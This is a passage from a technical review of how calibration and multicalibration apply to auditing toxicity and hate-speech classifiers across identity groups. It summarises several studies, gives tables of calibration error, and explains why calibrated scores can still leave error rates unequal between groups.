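Noise of this kind shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comments, and Surana's results follow that pattern closely. Each error multiplied by the square root of the group's size is between 0.9 and 1.5 for all eight groups and for the comments without an identity. Surana calls the gaps significant because their confidence intervals exclude zero, but the intervals have the same bias. The interval for women runs from 0.026 to 0.060, and the estimate, 0.029, is almost at the bottom. The results therefore don't show that the classifier is worse calibrated for Jewish people than for women. An auditor could avoid the problem by measuring how far scores are too high or too low in each group and band, and putting Cherian and Candès's simultaneous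 bounds around those measurements.

The harm from reweighting is much clearer, because an extra error of 0.23 on 276 comments is too large to be noise. Reweighting did improve one kind of ranking, since the chance that a toxic comment that mentioned no identity scored higher than a harmless one about Muslims rose from 82% to 91%. But the share of harmless comments about White people that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, including one that merely described someone's skin as white.

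Part of the reason is probably that reweighting gives toxic and harmless comments about a group roughly equal weight in training, even if only 20% of the real ones are toxic. In that case, it multiplies the odds of toxicity by four, so a comment with a true 50% chance of being toxic gets a score of 0.8. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average score of harmless comments about White people fell.

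Group DRO removed the differences between groups by making the scores worse for everyone. The calibration error for comments without an identity rose from 0.010 to 0.118. (Surana gives 0.134 for all comments together, which doesn't fit the other figures, since the overall error can't exceed the average error of the parts.) This classifier would pass a test that measured only the gaps between groups, but it would fail multicalibration, which requires a small error in every group.

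Simple repairs after training didn't help. Rescaling all the scores by a single number changed nothing, and setting a separate threshold for each group barely reduced the gap in mistakes for White people and widened it for Muslims. Leaving the 30% least certain comments to human moderators cut the classifier's mistakes from 5.4% to 0.8% overall, but at least 14% of its decisions about comments that mention White people were still wrong. Surana counted a comment that mentioned several identities under only one of them, so the study provides no evidence about intersections.

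### Testing the repair on toxic comments

Surana did not try multicalibration, but Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, had already tested it on about 450,000 comments from Civil Comments, also with DistilBERT. Their groups overlapped and included comments about Muslims and comments about Black people. They compared Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm with a newer one and with isotonic regression, which maps old scores to new ones using the same rising curve for every group.

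| Method | Overall calibration error | Error for the worst group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.021 | 0.065 | 91.5% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 0.013 | 0.047 | 91.5% |
| Newer multicalibration algorithm | 0.004 | 0.043 | 91.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.002 | 0.032 | 91.6% |

The method that ignores groups did best, even for the worst group. It gives all texts with the same old score the same new score, so it could not have fixed the example at the start of this section, where 0.8 should stay 0.8 for one group and become 0.5 for the other. Its success suggests that the scores were mostly wrong in the same direction for every group. The multicalibration algorithms also have to estimate many separate corrections, each from fewer comments, so they can fit noise.

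Hansen and colleagues recommend trying ordinary calibration first. The multicalibration algorithms were sensitive to their settings, and finding good ones could take hours. But the experiment included only groups with at least 0.5% of the data, or about 2,250 comments. It therefore can't show whether a single calibration curve would be enough for small intersections, where scores may differ more.

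### Two uses with language models

Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, extended multicalibration from single scores to a language model's probabilities for every possible next word, and used it to change the model's output rather than to measure it. For BERT, which fills in missing words, they adjusted the probabilities so that sentences about women and sentences about men would be about equally likely to get words from six lists, including stereotypically male jobs and unpleasant words.

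Their measure multiplies the share of prompts about one gender by the gap between that gender's rate and the overall rate, much as rich subgroup fairness does. They kept it below 0.002. If half of the prompts concern each gender, the rates for women and men can differ by at most 0.8 percentage points. That difference is proportionally larger when the words are rarer. If the listed words make up 1% of all completions, the limit still allows 0.6% for one gender and 1.4% for the other.

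BERT's loss on randomly hidden words barely changed after the adjustment, going from 9.9291 to 9.9285, but this measure might not detect much damage because the original model already does so badly on it. In the usual units, a loss of 9.93 means a perplexity of about 20,500, which is not far from guessing at random among BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens.

The experiment tested gender bias in word choice, not toxicity. A developer could apply the same method to a list of slurs and prompts about different groups, but equal rates could still be high. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about false negatives, which a system can reduce to zero for every group by flagging everything.

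Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, come closer to an audit. They took a language model's estimates of whether its answers were right and corrected them within groups. Some groups were defined by topic, such as medicine, and others by the model's written reasoning, such as whether it had considered several plausible answers.

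The reasoning groups exposed errors that canceled out within a topic. After correction by topic, the estimates for one set of answers about computer security averaged 76%, close to the 75% of answers that were right. But 50% were right where the model had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the rest. Adding the reasoning groups lowered the mean squared error by 4.5% to 15% on four sets of questions.

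They also tested the method on safety, predicting whether people had labeled a response as unsafe.

| Correction | Mean squared error | Squared calibration error, worst topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.552 |
| By topic | 0.107 | 0.068 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.102 | 0.106 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the topics. The reasoning groups helped a little on average, but the worst topic seemed to get worse, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The topics were subjects of requests, not targeted groups, so the test doesn't show whether the predictions were equally reliable for hate about Muslims and hate about women. Someone auditing hate speech scores could still add groups for kinds of text, such as sweeping claims about a whole people. That might keep the scores accurate when an intervention replaces slurs with politely worded hate.

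Fedorova and colleagues also applied corrections fitted to one set of questions to another set. In three of the twelve combinations, correcting by topic made the estimates less accurate. In one case, the mean squared error rose from 0.23 to 0.43, although corrections fitted to the second set would have lowered it to 0.13. Different question sets probably vary more than a model's outputs before and after an intervention, but the result is a good reason to check old corrections before reusing them.

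### What calibrated scores leave unequal

Multicalibration makes scores match the labels, so it can't correct biased labels. If annotators label harmless texts about a group as toxic, even perfectly calibrated scores reproduce the error, and a reduction in toxicity looks smaller than it is, as it does when a classifier raises false alarms. Where annotators disagree about what is toxic, calibrated scores also reflect the views of whoever supplied the labels.

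Checking whether a score means the same for every group also takes many labels. Estimating the share of toxic texts in one score band to within 10 percentage points takes up to about 96 labels. Ten bands would therefore take up to about 960 labels per group, and the 78 pairs of ToxiGen's groups would take up to about 75,000. Repeating the check after the intervention would take as many again. An auditor who needs only each pair's average toxicity rate needs a tenth as many labels.

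Even perfectly calibrated scores can produce very different error rates. Suppose a filter blocks texts that score above 0.5:

| 1,000 texts about each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts scored 0.8 (of which toxic) | 500 (400) | 100 (80) |
| Texts scored 0.1 (of which toxic) | 500 (50) | 900 (90) |
| Hate missed | 11% | 53% |
| Harmless text blocked | 18% | 2% |

Every score means the same for both groups, yet the filter misses more than half of the hate about B and blocks far more harmless text about A. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between calibration and equal error rates. A developer could lower the threshold for B to catch more hate, but the filter would next block the texts scored 0.1, nine in ten of which are harmless.

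Calibration also doesn't make an intervention work equally well for every group. With accurate scores, an auditor could find that toxicity fell by 60% for one group and 10% for another, but the developer would have to change the intervention to close that gap.
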